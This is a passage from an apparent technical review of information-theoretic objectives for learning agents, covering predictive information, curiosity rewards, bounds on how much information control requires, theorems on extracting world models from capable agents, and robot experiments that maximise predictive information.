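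Learning progress did poorly here, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the agent compared its current network with a copy at most two training steps old. The differences between the two were probably tiny and noisy.

NDIGO's success depended on how far ahead it predicted. When Azar and colleagues replaced the jumping object with one that wandered randomly from cell to cell, the agents that predicted one or two steps ahead spent about 350 of the 400 steps watching it. The four-step agent ignored it and spent 291 steps with the still object. Shorter predictions worked better in a six-room maze, where the one-step and two-step agents reached the last room in 68% and 82% of episodes. The five-step and ten-step agents never reached it, and neither did ICM.

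Once the agent's predictions are accurate, the average reward is the mutual information between the latest observation and a later one, given the agent's earlier history and its actions. The reward is therefore a form of predictive information that excludes everything the agent already knew. The agent gets no reward for observing a clock or an echo, because it can predict them without looking, but it keeps getting reward for observing the wandering object. This is true even when it fully understands how the object moves, because each look shows where the object is now.

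An agent can keep gaining information about a changing situation even after it has nothing left to learn about a fixed rule. It can also create uncertainty for itself and be rewarded for removing it. In the last room of the maze, an object jumped to a random place whenever the agent bumped into it. In one recorded run, the agent went past a still object it had not yet found, chased the movable one until it was stuck in a corner, and only then went back.

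### One framework for several objectives

Hafner and colleagues derive many of these objectives from one formula. They write x for everything the agent observes and z for the variables it does not observe directly or chooses for itself, such as the rules of the world or its own actions. The agent minimises

D( p(x,z) || τ(x,z) ),

where p describes what actually happens and τ is a target that serves as both the agent's model and its preferences. If τ can represent how x and z depend on each other, part of the formula rewards mutual information between them. The result depends on which variables z includes:

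| Variables in z | Effect of past observations | Effect on the choice of future observations |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the world | Fit the model to the data | Seek information gain about the rules |
| Hidden state of the world | Learn a useful internal description | Seek information gain about the state |
| Actions | None, since they have already happened | Seek influence, as in empowerment |
| Skills (longer patterns of behaviour) | None, for the same reason | Find skills with distinguishable results |

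The copy-or-invert switch shows how two of these terms fit together. The information that the rule and the action jointly give about the result is

I(rule, A; O) = I(A;O) + I(rule; O|A).

Under the agent's beliefs, this sum is 0 + 1 bits on the first trial and 1 + 0 bits on every later one. Even a short-sighted agent that maximises the sum would try the switch at once, because 1 bit is more than the 0.53 bits for the faulty lamp. But the sum is still 1 bit after the agent has learned the rule, so it doesn't show whether the agent is learning or using what it knows.

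Still's score includes the information that the agent's state gives about future observations, whereas the framework's exploration terms count only information about z that past observations do not already provide. An agent looking at a working clock knows the current reading, so it gets no exploration reward, but Still's score is 3.58 bits at every step.

Hafner and colleagues expect agents of this kind to settle into a "niche", visiting observations in proportion to how well their model can learn to predict them. They recommend flexible models because these make the niche larger. The paper shows that the objectives are related, but it contains no experiments and does not show that combining them works better. The mutual information terms are lower bounds that get closer to the true values as the model improves, so a bound can rise because the model predicts better, because the agent behaves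 differently, or both.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start from the idea that the world is always too large for an agent to model completely. The agent should therefore keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. They treat it as a small program running inside a much larger computation, and propose to measure its capacity to adapt by its interactivity:

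interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Behaviour here means the sequence of observations and actions, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complicated to describe from scratch but simple to describe given its past behaviour. Interactivity resembles past-future information, but it applies to a single sequence and needs no probabilities.

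Interactivity includes how well the agent's past predicts its future actions, so the echo of random words has almost none. The future words take about 3 bits each to describe with or without the past. A working clock also has little interactivity, because a short program can produce all its readings. But an agent that memorises a random string of 1,000 bits and then recites it has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits, although it may have learned nothing about the world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and this agent needs enough capacity to store the whole string.

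No program can compute K in general, so the estimate uses prediction error instead. The agent imagines a stretch of its future and compares two predictors on it, one frozen as it is now and one that keeps learning along the way. The estimated interactivity is the frozen predictor's squared error minus the learning predictor's. It is therefore a form of learning progress, and it drops to zero if the agent stops learning.

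In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. A simple linear predictor forecast these actions, and a neural network chose them to maximise the estimated interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which the predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Adding layers raised interactivity a lot, and widening them raised it slightly. Networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

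This is a useful test of whether a network can keep learning, but it isn't evidence that the agent accumulates knowledge, because there was no outside world to learn about and the agent kept earning reward by changing its own behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn other behaviours that are no more demanding.

### When the score is a fair measure of learning

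Captured information is a fair measure of learning when the agent's behaviour stays the same and the test uses fresh observations. If the behaviour has changed, one can test both the old and new models on the new experience. Any improvement of the new model over the old one is learning, and the rest of the change in the score comes from the different experience. For the agent that went from 2 words to 8, the old model predicts the new words perfectly, so none of the 2-bit increase is learning.

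Even this comparison covers only what the agent does. An agent that always presses the push-button may not know what happens if it leaves the button alone. Finding out requires testing its model on actions it does not usually take, which Little and Sommer's measure does by giving every action equal weight.

I(S,A;O) contains no model, so it can reflect learning only indirectly, when an agent needs knowledge to find experience that is both varied and predictable. How much knowledge it needs depends on the world. Someone who flips the copy-or-invert switch at random without looking at the light produces the maximum of 1 bit. In the world with one reliable and one unreliable state, random actions score 0.50 bits and the best policy scores 0.585, so the agent's knowledge can add at most 0.085 bits.

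## Theorems on prediction, control and success at tasks

A task can require knowledge that adds nothing to an agent's predictive score. An agent that flips the copy-or-invert switch at random gets the full bit without knowing which rule the switch follows, but it has to learn the rule to keep the light on.

Prediction and control also affect different quantities. An agent that predicts well has a low H(O|S,A), because it can tell from its state and action what it will observe, while tight control gives a low H(O), because the agent makes the same observation occur every time. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to press the lamp's button can predict every result, but the lamp is still on half the time. Touchette and Lloyd make the same distinction in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. To stabilise a system, a controller must reduce the system's entropy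 even for observers who know nothing about the controller.

### A bit that always ends at 0

Suppose a fresh random bit appears at each step. The agent reads it and flips it if it is 1. The next bit the agent observes is always 0, so control is perfect, and H(O) and the predictive score are both 0. If the agent predicted the bit without changing it, the score would be 1 bit.

Maximising predictive information therefore conflicts with keeping the world in one chosen state, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. The control term in Still's policy doesn't remove this conflict, because it favours predictable results, whatever they are.

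A task reward reduces the conflict. Suppose the agent gets one unit of reward for each 0, with weight α, and there is no penalty on memory. If p is the share of 0s, the agent maximises h(p) + αp, and the best share is

p = 2^α / (1 + 2^α).

When the weight α is 1, the agent produces a 0 two thirds of the time. To reach 99%, α must be about 6.6, and no finite α makes the agent produce a 0 every time.

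### How much a controller has to know

A controller without feedback chooses its actions without regard to the system's state. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any such controller could achieve from any starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that a controller with feedback satisfies

H(X) − H(O) ≤ B + I(X;C).

Here X is the system before the action, O is the system afterwards, and C is everything the controller knows and does, which corresponds to the pair (S,A). Each bit of information about the system lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

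In the one-bit case, B is 0, because flipping a bit or leaving it alone never reduces its entropy. The agent removes 1 bit of entropy, so it needs at least 1 bit of information, and reading the bit gives it exactly 1 bit. With the rocker switch, pressing "off" turns the lamp off whatever state it was in, so B is 1 bit and the controller needs no information.

The proof has three steps:

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller is in a particular state c. On these occasions it acts just like a controller without feedback that always does c, so it reduces the entropy by at most B.
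2. Averaging over all values of c gives H(X|C) − H(O|C) ≤ B.
3. Since H(X) = H(X|C) + I(X;C) and H(O) is at least H(O|C), the theorem follows.

The last step drops the term I(C;O), which is the predictive score. Keeping it gives a stronger result:

[H(X) − H(O)] + I(S,A;O) ≤ B + I(X;S,A).

Control and prediction therefore share one budget. If every action only rearranges the system's states, as in the one-bit case, B is 0 and the two sides are equal. These are the values in bits when the original bit is random:

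| What the agent does | Information about the bit | Entropy removed | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bit, flips it if it is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads the bit, leaves it alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the bit, flips it on a coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads it with a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, flips it if the reading is 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Uses the same sensor, leaves the bit alone | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

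An agent can also raise its score by adding entropy. If the original bit is 0 nine times in ten, reading it gives 0.47 bits of information. If the agent first flips the bit with probability 1/2, it adds 0.53 bits of entropy and scores 1 bit.

The original bound can be quite loose. *Proof Explained*, an online tutorial, gives the example of a random five-bit string that changes to 00000 if the agent guesses it correctly and otherwise stays the same. Suppose the agent sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last. The entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83, and B is 1 bit, so the theorem implies that the agent has at least 1.17 bits of information. It actually has 4. Adding the predictive score, 1.89 bits in this case, raises the lower bound to 3.06.

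The tutorial also explains why B has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000, and only two strings are possible at the start. An agent that can tell them apart uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. An agent that can't tell them apart guesses wrong half the time and adds at least 2.48 bits. If B were the best result an agent without feedback could get from this start alone, the theorem would imply that the first agent can remove at most −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but it removes 1. The correct value of B is 0, because an agent without feedback can avoid adding entropy when the string is already known at the start.

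Reducing entropy is also only part of most tasks. An agent that flips the bit whenever it is 0 always ends up with a 1, and an agent that flips it whenever it is 1 always ends up with a 0, but both remove the same amount of entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

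### Holding a bit against constant noise

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, studied controllers that have to keep a system steady indefinitely. Such a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. For a bit that flips by itself once a second on average, and that the controller keeps at 0 for a fraction p of the time, the minimum is

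(2p − 1) log₂[p/(1 − p)] bits per second.

The table compares this minimum with H(O), the highest possible predictive score for a single observation of the bit.

| Share of time at 0 | Information needed (bits per second) | Highest possible score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 2.54 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 6.50 | 0.08 |

Better control requires more information about the world but leaves less for the agent to predict. An agent's predictive score therefore doesn't reflect the information it uses for control.

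To keep the bit at 0 for 70% of the time, the controller that needs the least information flips a correct bit to 1 at a rate of about 0.43 times per second. It then has to correct wrong bits more often, but its actions depend less sharply on the bit's state, so they require less information. If the aim is instead to spread the system's states more widely than they would by themselves, the minimum can be negative. Leighton and colleagues found a case of this kind in which the best controller needs no information.

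### Extracting a world model from a capable agent

These limits concern information about the system's present state. A controller's choices must also suit the rules by which the system changes, and several theorems address how much we can infer about those rules from a controller's success.

The best-known early attempt is Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970), which people often cite as proof that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises its environment's entropy must have a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, such as always pressing "off" on the rocker switch, which is weak evidence that the agent has a world model.

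Richens and colleagues instead consider an agent that can pursue many different goals. The world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and some goals can be met by completing any one of several sequences. They assume that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

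They prove that the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.9, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.045 if the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. If it is only 10% as successful, the limit is 0.13, but this falls to 0.013 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must therefore reflect the world's probabilities accurately if it is at least 10% as successful as the best possible agent on long enough goals.

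The proof works by offering the agent bets. In the lamp example, the faulty button works nine times in ten. Suppose the agent must press it ten times, starting each time with the lamp off. The agent's first action commits it to betting either that the lamp will light at most r times or that it will light more than r times, and it succeeds if that bet is correct. The best agent chooses the more likely outcome. At r = 8, "more than 8" has a probability of 0.74, but at r = 9, "more than 9" has a probability of only 0.35. The agent therefore switches its bet from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 9, which shows that the button works about nine times in ten. More presses give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, so its switching point is less exact.

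Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

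Goals with several steps are essential, because an agent can be optimal at achieving immediate results while its policy reveals nothing definite about any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully visible worlds and deterministic agents. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) questions the assumption that the agent is competent at every goal, arguing that this is unattainable in a world much larger than the agent. Success at a limited set of goals implies an accurate model of only some parts of the world.

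### How much an optimal policy reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask what an observer can learn from an agent with a single goal. The agent sees the world's state and always takes the same action in the same state. Its reward depends on the state, and its policy earns the most reward possible in its world. The observer knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, and initially considers all sets of probabilities equally likely.

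In a world with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world. For a world like the lamp, with two states and two actions, this is 2 bits. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, whether the agent maximises its total over a limited time, a total that counts later rewards for less, or a long-run average. (If the agent acts only once, every state must be a possible starting state.)

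The proof divides the possible worlds according to which policy is best:

1. There are mⁿ possible policies, because the agent chooses one of m actions in each of n states.
2. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds.
3. Two policies earn exactly the same reward only in a set of worlds with zero probability, so ties don't matter.
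4. Learning the best policy narrows the possible worlds to one of mⁿ equal parts, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

This result is precise, but the amount of information is small. With 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy gives 46 bits, while a full description of the world requires 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent with one goal needs to know only which action is best in each state. The agents that Richens and colleagues consider reveal much more because they succeed at many different goals.

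The result also depends on the observer's initial beliefs. Harwood and colleagues extend it to other beliefs that treat all the actions alike, but ties between actions are common in practice. Most buttons on a remote control do nothing while the television is off, for example, so the right choice among them reveals nothing. The theorem covers only optimal policies without memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal ones to future work. The observer must also know that the policy is optimal. The policy would carry the same information if a designer had written it, so the result doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

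### From success to prediction, but not back

These theorems support the claim that an agent competent at varied tasks has information about the world, but they don't show that maximising predictive information makes an agent competent at a given task. According to Richens and colleagues, an accurate model of all the transitions would be enough to plan for any well-defined goal. But an agent that reaches the highest predictive score by repeating a loop never gets such a model.

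The conflict between control and predictive information disappears if the goal keeps changing. Suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether the next bit should be 0 or 1, and the agent sees both the coin and the original bit. If the agent always produces the right bit, H(O) is 1 bit and its state and action fully determine the next observation, so it scores the full 1 bit. But an agent that always produces the wrong bit gets the same score.

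## Experiments with robots

Nearly all the robots in these experiments maximised the sensor-only measure over a single step, I(S;S'), rather than Still's score, I(S,A;O). The main experiments date from 2008 to 2014. They used very small neural networks or tables of probabilities and took place mostly in simulation.

Some of their results are nevertheless relevant to Still's objective. I(S;S') leaves out only what the action adds to the state-action score, so a robot that increases I(S;S') also increases a lower bound on that score. The two measures are equal if the robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, always produces the same command for the same reading.

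The experiments have hardly tested the other half of Still's proposal, the choice of what to remember. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), an introduction to measures of this kind, notes that researchers have so far implemented the maximisation for agents without memory.

In these experiments, the researchers mostly measured how the robots moved. Such measurements can show which behaviour the objective produces in a given body, but showing that the robot has acquired a better world model would require testing its predictions.

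### One robot among obstacles

In 2008, Nihat Ay, Ralf Der and their co-workers studied a two-wheeled robot in a rectangular arena with several obstacles. They measured the mutual information between the robot's past and future sensor values as it behaved in different ways. The mutual information was highest when the robot both explored the arena and responded to its surroundings, which made it a promising objective.

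The controllers in this early work used a single artificial neuron to drive each wheel. The neuron's one adjustable number, C, set how strongly the wheel's measured speed influenced the next command. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) reports that predictive information is highest when C is just above a critical value. At that level, the wheel tends to keep turning in the same direction, but a knock can still reverse it. If C is much higher, the wheel hardly responds to knocks.

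Estimating mutual information takes a lot of data, and a robot can't wait hours before each adjustment to its controller. In 2008, Ay and his co-workers reduced this problem by showing that if a linear model describes how the sensor readings change, the value of the mutual information affects only the size of the adjustments, not the form of the learning rule.

### Chains of robots

Zahedi and colleagues wanted a rule that did not assume any particular kind of controller. Their robots stored everything in tables and repeated three steps:

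1. Update the frequency of each sensor reading, p(s).
2. Update the model p(s'|s,a), by counting which reading followed each pair of reading and action.
3. Change the probability of each action by P(a|s) [F(s,a) − average F] / (n + 1), where n is the number of steps so far and the average covers the actions the robot takes after reading s.

The quantity F determines which actions gain:

F(s,a) = p(s) Σ p(s'|s,a) log₂ [p(s'|s)/p(s')], summed over s'.

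An action gains probability if it leads to readings that usually follow s but are less common overall. This rule has p(s'|s) inside the logarithm where Still's G has p(s'|s,a), and this difference makes the rule reinforce habits. Suppose an agent presses the lamp's push-button 60% of the time, whether the lamp is on or off. Leaving out the common factor p(s), pressing has a value of log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.26 bits and waiting has a value of log₂(0.4/0.5) = −0.32 bits. The rule therefore makes the agent press increasingly often, until it always does. Still's G stays at 1 bit for both actions as this happens.

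Like Still and Precup's formula, the rule treats the frequencies of the readings as fixed, although they depend on the policy.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the rule on simulated two-wheeled robots, each 10 centimetres across, in an empty arena of 8 by 8 metres. The robots were either single or hinged together in chains of three or five. Either each wheel had its own controller, or a single controller ran both wheels of a robot. The controllers could not communicate. Each sensed only the actual speed of its own wheel or wheels, in four coarse steps, and set the desired speed. Every run lasted a million control steps, or about 28 simulated hours.

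| Robots in chain | Controllers | Share of maximum score reached | Score per robot, measured afterwards in finer steps (bits, maximum 9.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One per robot | 42% | 2.60 |
| 3 | One per robot | 23% | 1.59 |
| 5 | One per robot | 23% | 1.70 |
| 1 | One per wheel | 92% | 4.01 |
| 3 | One per wheel | 42% | 2.25 |
| 5 | One per wheel | 42% | 2.39 |

The score rose in all six cases. To measure exploration, Zahedi and colleagues divided the arena into 400 patches and calculated the entropy of the middle robot's visits to them. Every chain eventually covered the whole arena, but the five-robot chain with a controller per wheel did so fastest, followed by the three-robot chain with a controller per wheel. The single robot with a controller per wheel took much longer, although its score was by far the highest.

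The single robot's score came from a simple pattern of wheel speeds. When the robot drove straight, each wheel alternated between a higher and a lower speed because it could not reach the commanded speed within one step. About one time in twenty at the lower speed, the controller broke this pattern and the wheel changed direction. Each wheel therefore often ran at all four speeds, higher and lower in both directions, and its current speed predicted the next one well.

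In a chain, the other robots push and pull on every wheel. This makes a wheel's speed harder to predict from its own last reading, which lowers the score. But the same coupling keeps the chain moving. In the three-robot chain, a controller at full speed reversed its command about 40% of the time. If only one reversed, the rest of the chain dragged its wheel along, and its sensor still showed the old direction. About four controllers had to reverse together to turn the chain around, which has a probability of roughly 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so the chain travelled a long way between reversals.

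A single controller for both wheels can do everything that two separate ones can, yet it did worse. Zahedi and colleagues investigated why by building such a controller from the two that the single robot had learned. After another million steps of learning, it was practically unchanged and its score was still close to the maximum, so the original controller had got stuck in a poorer solution. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that using separate controllers rules out many poor solutions by restricting the search, but they did not prove this.

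This experiment is good evidence that the rule raises the score, and that coordination can arise between controllers that don't communicate. It is weaker evidence that maximising the score causes a robot to explore. The experiment compared different bodies, and a long chain might travel further than a single robot under many other rules too. It didn't include a chain with a different objective. An earlier study by Der and co-workers avoids part of this problem, because it used the same five-robot chain throughout and varied only the settings of a fixed controller. Predictive information was high at the settings where the robots coordinated well.

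Zahedi and colleagues also tried between 3 and 30 speed steps, and the robots coordinated less well with more than 8 steps than with 4.

### A version for changing behaviour

I(S;S') is an average over long-run behaviour, but a robot that keeps changing what it does has no stable long-run frequencies. Martius and colleagues therefore measured predictive information within a short window that starts from a known reading. With a window of two steps, the measure is

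I(Sₜ; Sₜ₋₁ | Sₜ₋₂ = sₜ₋₂).

Time-local predictive information is the number of bits that the last sensor reading provides about the present one, given the reading two steps ago.

To calculate it, the robot predicts both later readings from the starting one and looks at the deviations. Suppose a small bump pushes the last reading away from its predicted value. This deviation helps to predict the present reading only if the robot's body and controller carry it forward. For a single sensor with small random disturbances of constant size, the measure is

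½ log₂(1 + L²) bits,

where L is the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one step. If deviations shrink by half, the measure is 0.16 bits. If they keep their size it is 0.5 bits, and if they double it is 1.16 bits.

Maximising the measure makes deviations from a stable movement grow instead of dying away, so it destabilises whatever the robot is doing. A single neuron that feeds back on itself shows the effect most clearly. With strong enough feedback, it has two stable states, one positive and one negative. While the neuron is in the positive state, the rule lowers its bias, a constant added to its input, until that state disappears and the neuron jumps to the negative one. The measure rises steadily until the jump, then falls. The rule then raises the bias until the neuron jumps back, and the cycle continues without outside noise.

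For a robot with many sensors, the measure compares the spread of the deviations after two steps with the spread of the one-step prediction errors. Martius and colleagues ignore the spread of the prediction errors when they adjust the controller, because they assume that the controller does not affect the noise. They argue that simple controllers mostly produce predictable movements anyway. But their rule for adjusting the controller then does not directly discourage noisy behaviour, so in practice it mainly rewards variety.

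### The Armband and the humanoid

Martius and colleagues applied the rule to two simulated robots. One, the Armband, was a flexible loop with 18 joints. Each joint had its own single-neuron controller, which sensed only that joint's position. The motors were weak, so the loop sagged under its own weight and could not simply form a wheel and roll.

No setting of the fixed controllers made the Armband travel far, but it began to roll when the controllers adapted quickly enough. The joints coordinated only through the forces they exerted on one another. The robot climbed over obstacles or reversed when it hit them, and turned back at walls. It stopped when the researchers switched the adaptation off and started to move again when they switched it back on.

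The switching test is good evidence that the continuing adaptation causes the movement. The distance measurements also support this conclusion, since they come from ten runs at each speed of adaptation and show a clear threshold. Other researchers had used artificial evolution to make the Armband roll, but that required many generations and a score designed for rolling.

The humanoid had 17 joints, all commanded by a single controller whose only input was the joint angles. Martius and colleagues put the robot in four situations: on flat ground, hanging from an elastic rope, attached to a high bar, and stuck in a narrow pit. They did three 40-minute runs in each situation, starting from slightly different poses. All twelve runs began with the same controller.

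The robot developed smooth, repetitive movements that lasted for a while before giving way to others. Over a few seconds, a small number of coordinated patterns accounted for most of its motion. Over longer periods the number grew as new patterns appeared, though old ones sometimes returned. The movements were more complex than those produced by a controller that did not adapt.

The researchers also compared the controllers' connection strengths, second by second. The strengths were more similar between runs in the same situation than between runs in different situations, and those from the pit differed most from the rest. The connection strengths therefore contained information about the robot's surroundings, although nobody had given the robot its location.

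This doesn't mean that the robot had learned anything lasting about those surroundings. Martius and colleagues prefer to call the changes in the controller "exploration dynamics" rather than "learning" because, they write, "actually nothing is learnt". The controller never settles on a final behaviour. It adapts to the present situation, and the adaptation soon makes its current behaviour unstable.

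One part of the robot learned in the ordinary sense. It was a linear model that predicted the next sensor readings from the current readings and commands, and training reduced its prediction error. Martius and colleagues set its learning rate high so that it could keep up with the changing behaviour despite its simplicity. The model probably forgot earlier behaviour about as fast as it adapted to new behaviour, but they did not test what it retained. They suggest that a further stage of learning could combine the robot's movement patterns into useful skills, but these experiments did not include one.

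### Physical robots and the people who watch them

In *Self-exploration of the stumpy robot with predictive information maximization*, Martius, Jahn and colleagues (2014) ran the algorithm on a real robot for the first time. This was a hard test because the method assumes small, regular errors, and Stumpy's sensors produced noisy signals with sudden peaks. The robot still developed several behaviours.

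Later work used the same rule to study how people perceive such robots. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) had 16 people interact with a small rolling robot, a commercial model of BB8 from Star Wars. In one session the robot kept adapting to raise its time-local predictive information, and in the other it used a fixed controller that had adapted beforehand. People tended to rate the adapting robot as warmer and less intelligent, but none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant.

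The table may explain the lower rating for intelligence. One side was open, and participants had to stop the robot from falling off. The robot could not sense the edge, and the adapting version approached it more often. The researchers had hoped people would think the robot was coming to see them, but only one participant mentioned anything like that.

In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 24 people and a table with a rim. The participants had to work out whether the two robots behaved differently, and could nudge them with a wand. They rated the adapting robot 0.83 points higher for warmth on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference. They also rated it as more likeable, lifelike and humanlike, but no more competent or intelligent.

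The cause of the difference is less certain. The adapting robot controlled its two motors directly, so it could wobble and roll backwards. The fixed robot used built-in software that kept it upright and moving forwards. People may have responded to the movement rather than to the adaptation. Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the lifelike ratings. They still attribute the warmth ratings to adaptation, partly because the earlier study found a similar tendency when both robots used the balancing software.

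According to their paper, the time-local rule needs sensor readings that change noticeably within two steps, so speed and acceleration are suitable but position in the room is not. Errors must be small and roughly Gaussian, which excludes sensors that sometimes drop out. The rule also replaces an average over many possible disturbances with the single one that occurred. This is exact only when adaptation is very slow, and these robots adapt quickly. Scheunemann and colleagues say that the assumptions no longer strictly hold once people push the robot around, but that its behaviour remains varied.

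They add that the rule does not produce skills such as walking or serving a person, so a useful robot would also need scripted behaviour or a task reward.

### Adding a task reward

In 2013, Zahedi and colleagues tested predictive information combined with a task reward. They thought that a robot exploring regular ways of moving would find some that help with almost any task. They compared the task reward alone, the task reward plus a bonus for I(S;S'), and the task reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the sensor readings, H(S). The entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not it is predictable, so comparing the two bonuses tests whether predictability helps.

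The learning method was the same in all cases. The computer made a random change to the controller's settings, tried both this change and its opposite for one episode each, and shifted the settings towards the better one. A batch is a round of such trials followed by an update. The researchers first tuned the method to work as well as possible without a bonus, which made the comparison a demanding test of the bonus.

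A cart had to swing up a pole and keep it upright near the centre of a track. It received a reward only while the pole was within 5 degrees of vertical. The researchers chose this task partly because success conflicts with the objective, since a balanced pole leaves little to predict. They tried four network designs and ran each setting 100 times for 10,000 batches. With the most successful design, a bonus for predictive information sped up learning during the first 4,000 batches. By about 5,000 batches, runs without a bonus had matched or overtaken all the others except those with the smallest bonus. The differences were not statistically significant. The entropy bonus improved both the speed of learning and the final result at every weight they tried.

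A six-legged walking robot with 12 motors received a reward for the distance it covered on flat ground. Its controller had a structure known to suit walking and only 32 adjustable numbers. Calculating the predictive information of all the joints together would have taken too long, so the researchers added up the values for 20 randomly chosen pairs of joints. In 100 runs of 250 batches per setting, neither bonus had a noticeable effect, as the robot already learned to walk quickly without one.

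A different six-legged robot had to escape from a walled square and received a reward only for its distance outside the walls. Its general-purpose controller had 156 adjustable numbers and nothing specific to legs or walking. Each setting was run 30 times, and the table gives the average number of batches before the robot reliably got 5 metres beyond the walls. The bonus was worth at most about 1% of the largest task reward.

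| Height of walls | Without a bonus | With a bonus for predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The predictive information bonus helped more when the escape was harder. But after long training, robots with a bonus did no better than those without, and sometimes did worse. The entropy bonus gave similar results, and predictive information did not do better than entropy on any of the three tasks.

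Zahedi and colleagues argue that the bonuses speed up escape because the task gives little reward early on. A robot that rarely leaves the trap gets zero reward for almost every change to its controller, so it can't learn which changes help. Either bonus encourages varied movement until the robot gets out by chance and can learn from the task reward. After that, the bonus keeps rewarding movements that the task doesn't need, which probably explains the poorer final results.

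They also suggest that entropy worked better for the pole because the cart and pole follow simple deterministic laws. There were no further regularities to discover, and the predictability term may have dampened exploration. The way they calculated the bonus may also have contributed, because it used the pole's angle but not its speed. The angle alone does not show which way the pole is swinging, so even perfectly regular swinging would have looked partly unpredictable.

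The researchers concluded that adding one-step predictive information to a task reward is not generally a good idea with this type of learning. They proposed several remedies:

- reduce the weight of the bonus over time;
- combine the two rewards in some other way, for example by multiplying them;
- use the gradient of predictive information, the direction in which it rises fastest, to choose changes to the controller in place of random ones;
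- try measures of how strongly the robot's actions cause its sensor readings.

Reducing the weight on predictive information would probably improve the final results, but Zahedi and colleagues avoided it because it gradually removes the drive that was meant to keep the robot learning.

These results are the strongest evidence in this group of experiments, because there were many runs and only the reward differed between conditions. They count against one use of the sensor-only measure, but they are less informative about Still's objective, because the bonuses came from single sensors or pairs of joints and ignored the actions. By contrast, Prokopenko and co-workers had reported in 2006 that a snake-like robot moved more robustly when its evolution rewarded predictive information as well as distance travelled.

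### Larger robot experiments since 2020

Recent research on robot exploration seems to favour objectives other than predictive information. *Learning What Matters* (2026) divides the usual methods into those that reward gathering information to reduce uncertainty and those based on curiosity, which may, for example, reward prediction errors.

*PI-QT-Opt* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used predictive information for a different purpose, to train how a neural network represents what a robot arm senses in a kitchen. Its measure is closer to Still's than the sensor-only one is, because it includes the action. It is the mutual information between the present state and action, on one side, and the next state, next action and reward, on the other.

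The network turns the camera image, the arm's position and the action into a short description, which it then uses to pick out what happened next from among alternatives taken from other moments. The better it does this, the more information the description must contain about the future. Another term penalises details of the present that don't help to predict the future, much as Still's λ penalises memory. The arm chooses the actions with the highest expected task reward, not those that would raise the prediction score. Predictive training affects this choice only by shaping the network layers that both calculations share.

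The arm trained entirely in simulation on tasks such as picking up an object, knocking it over or moving it next to another. Computer processing made the simulated images look more realistic. The researchers then tested the trained networks on a real arm, with these average success rates:

| Task | With predictive training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an object | 22.9% | 13.9% |
| Picking up an object | 42.0% | 28.7% |
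| Knocking over an object | 54.6% | 36.2% |

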